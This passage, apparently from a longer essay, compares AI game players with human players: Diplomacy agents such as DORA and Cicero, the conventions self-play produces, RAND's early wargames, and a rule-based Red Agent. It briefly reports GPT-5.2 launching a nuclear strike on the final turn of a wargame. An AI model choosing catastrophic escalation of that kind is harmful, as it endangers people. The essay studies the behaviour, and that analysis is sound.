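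Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs the support of a neighbouring unit, which may belong to another player, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so allies have to guess each other's plans.

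In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, in which copies of an agent play each other. At each turn, DORA takes a set of promising orders for every player, estimates how good the resulting positions would be, and searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium among those orders.

DORA first played leading human players in a two-player version, France against Austria. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall score was 78%. A program trained specifically against DORA could still beat it in most games, so DORA's play had weaknesses that the human experts did not exploit enough to win overall.

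DORA's results differed in the seven-player version, where Bakhtin and colleagues tested it against other programs, including SearchBot, which had learned from human games. They also built an agent that first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. In each test, one agent faced six copies of another. After a draw, a player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

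| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% |
| Agent that started from human games | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separate training runs) |

DORA was slightly below average among players that had learned from people, while the agent that started from human games did very well among them. The human games most likely caused the difference, although the two training procedures also differed in other ways. For instance, Bakhtin and colleagues stopped training the second agent early.

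Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice by the same method, changing only the random starting point. More surprisingly, the last cell of the table shows that one copy from either run scored far below average when it played six from the other. The two versions did not play well together, even though neither had a body or had learned from people.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the players in each training run settled on their own conventions. When two players attack a third, either can lead while the other supports, but the attack fails if both lead or both support. Drivers likewise need to agree on which side of the road to use. A newcomer with the wrong habit does badly, even if that habit works well elsewhere. In the two-player version, each side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no ally to coordinate with and an unfamiliar style is much less of a disadvantage.

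DORA was probably not just a weak player, because the other agents did badly against six copies of it. It also scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that had learned from human games, so it could overcome the handicap of its unfamiliar conventions against weaker opponents. It is less certain whether those conventions would have mattered as much against people, because the seven-player tests included no human players.

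*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a later agent whose training relied on human play throughout. The agent starts from a policy that imitates human games, and during self-play a number λ sets how closely it must stick to that policy. At high values it plays much as people do, while at low values it departs from human play when another move looks better. Training includes a range of values, so the agent practises both kinds of move. The imitation policy never changes, which should keep the agent from developing conventions that no person would recognise.

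Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played the full game, in which players negotiate. It combined planning with a language model trained on human games and messages. Lamparth and colleagues describe its play as human-level. An agent that has to persuade people needs their language as well as their conventions about moves, so self-play from scratch would be even less likely to work for this version of the game.

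More recent work uses language models as the players. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy. In games where no agent used search, it averaged 23.0% against several other programs, including Cicero. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. Competent play does not show where a model's style comes from, because its training text may well include advice on Diplomacy.

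One way to test this would be to have a language model play without messages, first among six SearchBots and then among six DORAs. If it has learned human conventions, it should do much better among the SearchBots. If bodiless players share a style, it should have less trouble with the DORAs. That second outcome is unlikely, because the two DORA runs did poorly against each other.

### What happened in RAND's wargames

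Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) doesn't support the claim that Lamparth and colleagues cite it for, that early computer players used nuclear weapons more often than people. It is a history of wargaming at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, and people played both of the games it compares. Lamparth and colleagues assume that the supposed difference arose because computers lack moral values and human empathy.

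RAND's mathematicians designed the first game in the mid-1950s. Players managed 19 countries under fixed rules, and a table gave the damage from each kind of nuclear attack. One kind of hydrogen-bomb attack destroyed half of the target's capital and 30% of its population. In one early session, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running an imaginary Middle East then occupied both. The final session also ended in atomic war. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, said that a human player acts as "something like an analogue computer". That comparison may be how Emery's account became a story about computers.

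RAND's social scientists thought the game was unrealistic and built their own, which they ran four times in 1955 and 1956. Experts on each region, joined in the last round by State Department officials, played governments and could propose any plausible move. Referees judged the moves, and a committee called "Nature" added events such as famines and the deaths of leaders. No player used a nuclear weapon. According to a RAND summary, players felt a "crushing responsibility" and became cautious, even those who had called for bold policies elsewhere.

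Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral judgment. He admits it isn't certain why the players in the mathematicians' game launched so readily, and says they may not have taken it seriously or may have been testing its limits. The two games also differed in their rules and players, and there were only a few sessions of each. Still, having a body clearly wasn't enough to make people hold back. If Emery is right, the fear and sympathy that restrain people depend on the game feeling real. People who played Payne's nuclear game, with its menu and territorial score, might then behave more like the players in the mathematicians' game than like Kennedy.

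Emery also discusses Reid Pauly's study of 26 games that followed the social scientists' model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1958 and 1972. Almost two thirds of the participants who answered a survey reported intense or extreme emotional involvement. Players used nuclear weapons in only two games, when American troops faced serious defeat. GPT-5.2 gave a similar reason for its strike on the last turn of Payne's game, so a player who feels fear could make the same choice.

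RAND later replaced human players with computers. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes a Red Agent for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States. Analysts could choose between versions of each, named Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. The two agents were technically almost identical but behaved differently because people had given them different rules and strategies.

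Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, explains how the first Red Agent made decisions. Its designers described situations by 15 numbers, such as the location and level of the conflict, and stored an action for each of a small set of situations. In a new situation, the program found the nearest stored one and took the action that went with it. The distance between situations x and y was

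d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₅ − y₁₅)²].

An invented example with two numbers shows how much the designers controlled. Suppose the current situation is (3, 2). The stored situation (3, 4) is paired with "hold" and is 2 units away, while (6, 2) is paired with "attack" and is 3 units away, so Red holds. If the designers decide that the second number should count double, the first distance becomes 4 and the second stays at 3. Red now attacks, although nothing in the crisis has changed. Davis says the designers set these scales subjectively.

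In the programme's early experiments, a Soviet invasion in southwest Asia grew into a war in Europe and ended in intercontinental nuclear war. This is poor evidence that computers are more warlike than people, because the programme's main purpose was to study nuclear forces and its analysts needed scenarios in which those forces were used. The agents' lack of empathy does not explain the escalation, since their designers could have written rules that made the same agents surrender.

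Levin and Builder (1982) write in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* that one advantage of such players is that analysts can trace and repeat the reasons for their actions. The first Red Agent fell short of this, and Davis calls it essentially a black box. But if a player's rules are readable, an analyst can find the rule behind a launch and change it.

### Are these players a fair comparison?

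The self-play agents and apple gatherers show that players without bodies or training on human text can share, attack, or hunt together, depending on the reward and how scarce it is. Even with the same rewards, two training runs can settle on different conventions. So bodiless agents probably have no single way of playing.

One objection is that these learners are too unlike language models to serve as a control. The networks in Gathering had two hidden layers of 32 units each and were trained only on that game, without any language. Leibo and colleagues say that their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" rather than from conscious deliberation. DORA is somewhat closer, because it looks one turn ahead and uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. But it has no language either, so it cannot be told that it is the president of a country.

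The objection is correct that subtracting an apple gatherer's behaviour from GPT-5.2's would not isolate the effect of human text. But it is a weaker defence of the disembodiment explanation. If lacking a body makes players peaceful or ruthless, it should do so in simple players too, unless the effect depends on something only language models have. Defenders of the explanation would then have to identify that something, and the most obvious candidate is what the models learned from human text.

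They could also argue that the reward works like an appetite, so a learner that earns points only for apples is not free of needs. But a language model told to win territory has the same kind of goal. If a goal counts as a need, we can predict very little from a player's lack of a body unless we know its goal.

A closer control would be a large model trained only to predict records of games between agents like DORA. It would learn in much the same way as a base model, but without any human text. It could not read Payne's briefing because it would know no human language, so researchers could compare it with ordinary language models only in games that need no briefing, such as no-press Diplomacy or the repeated prisoner's dilemma.
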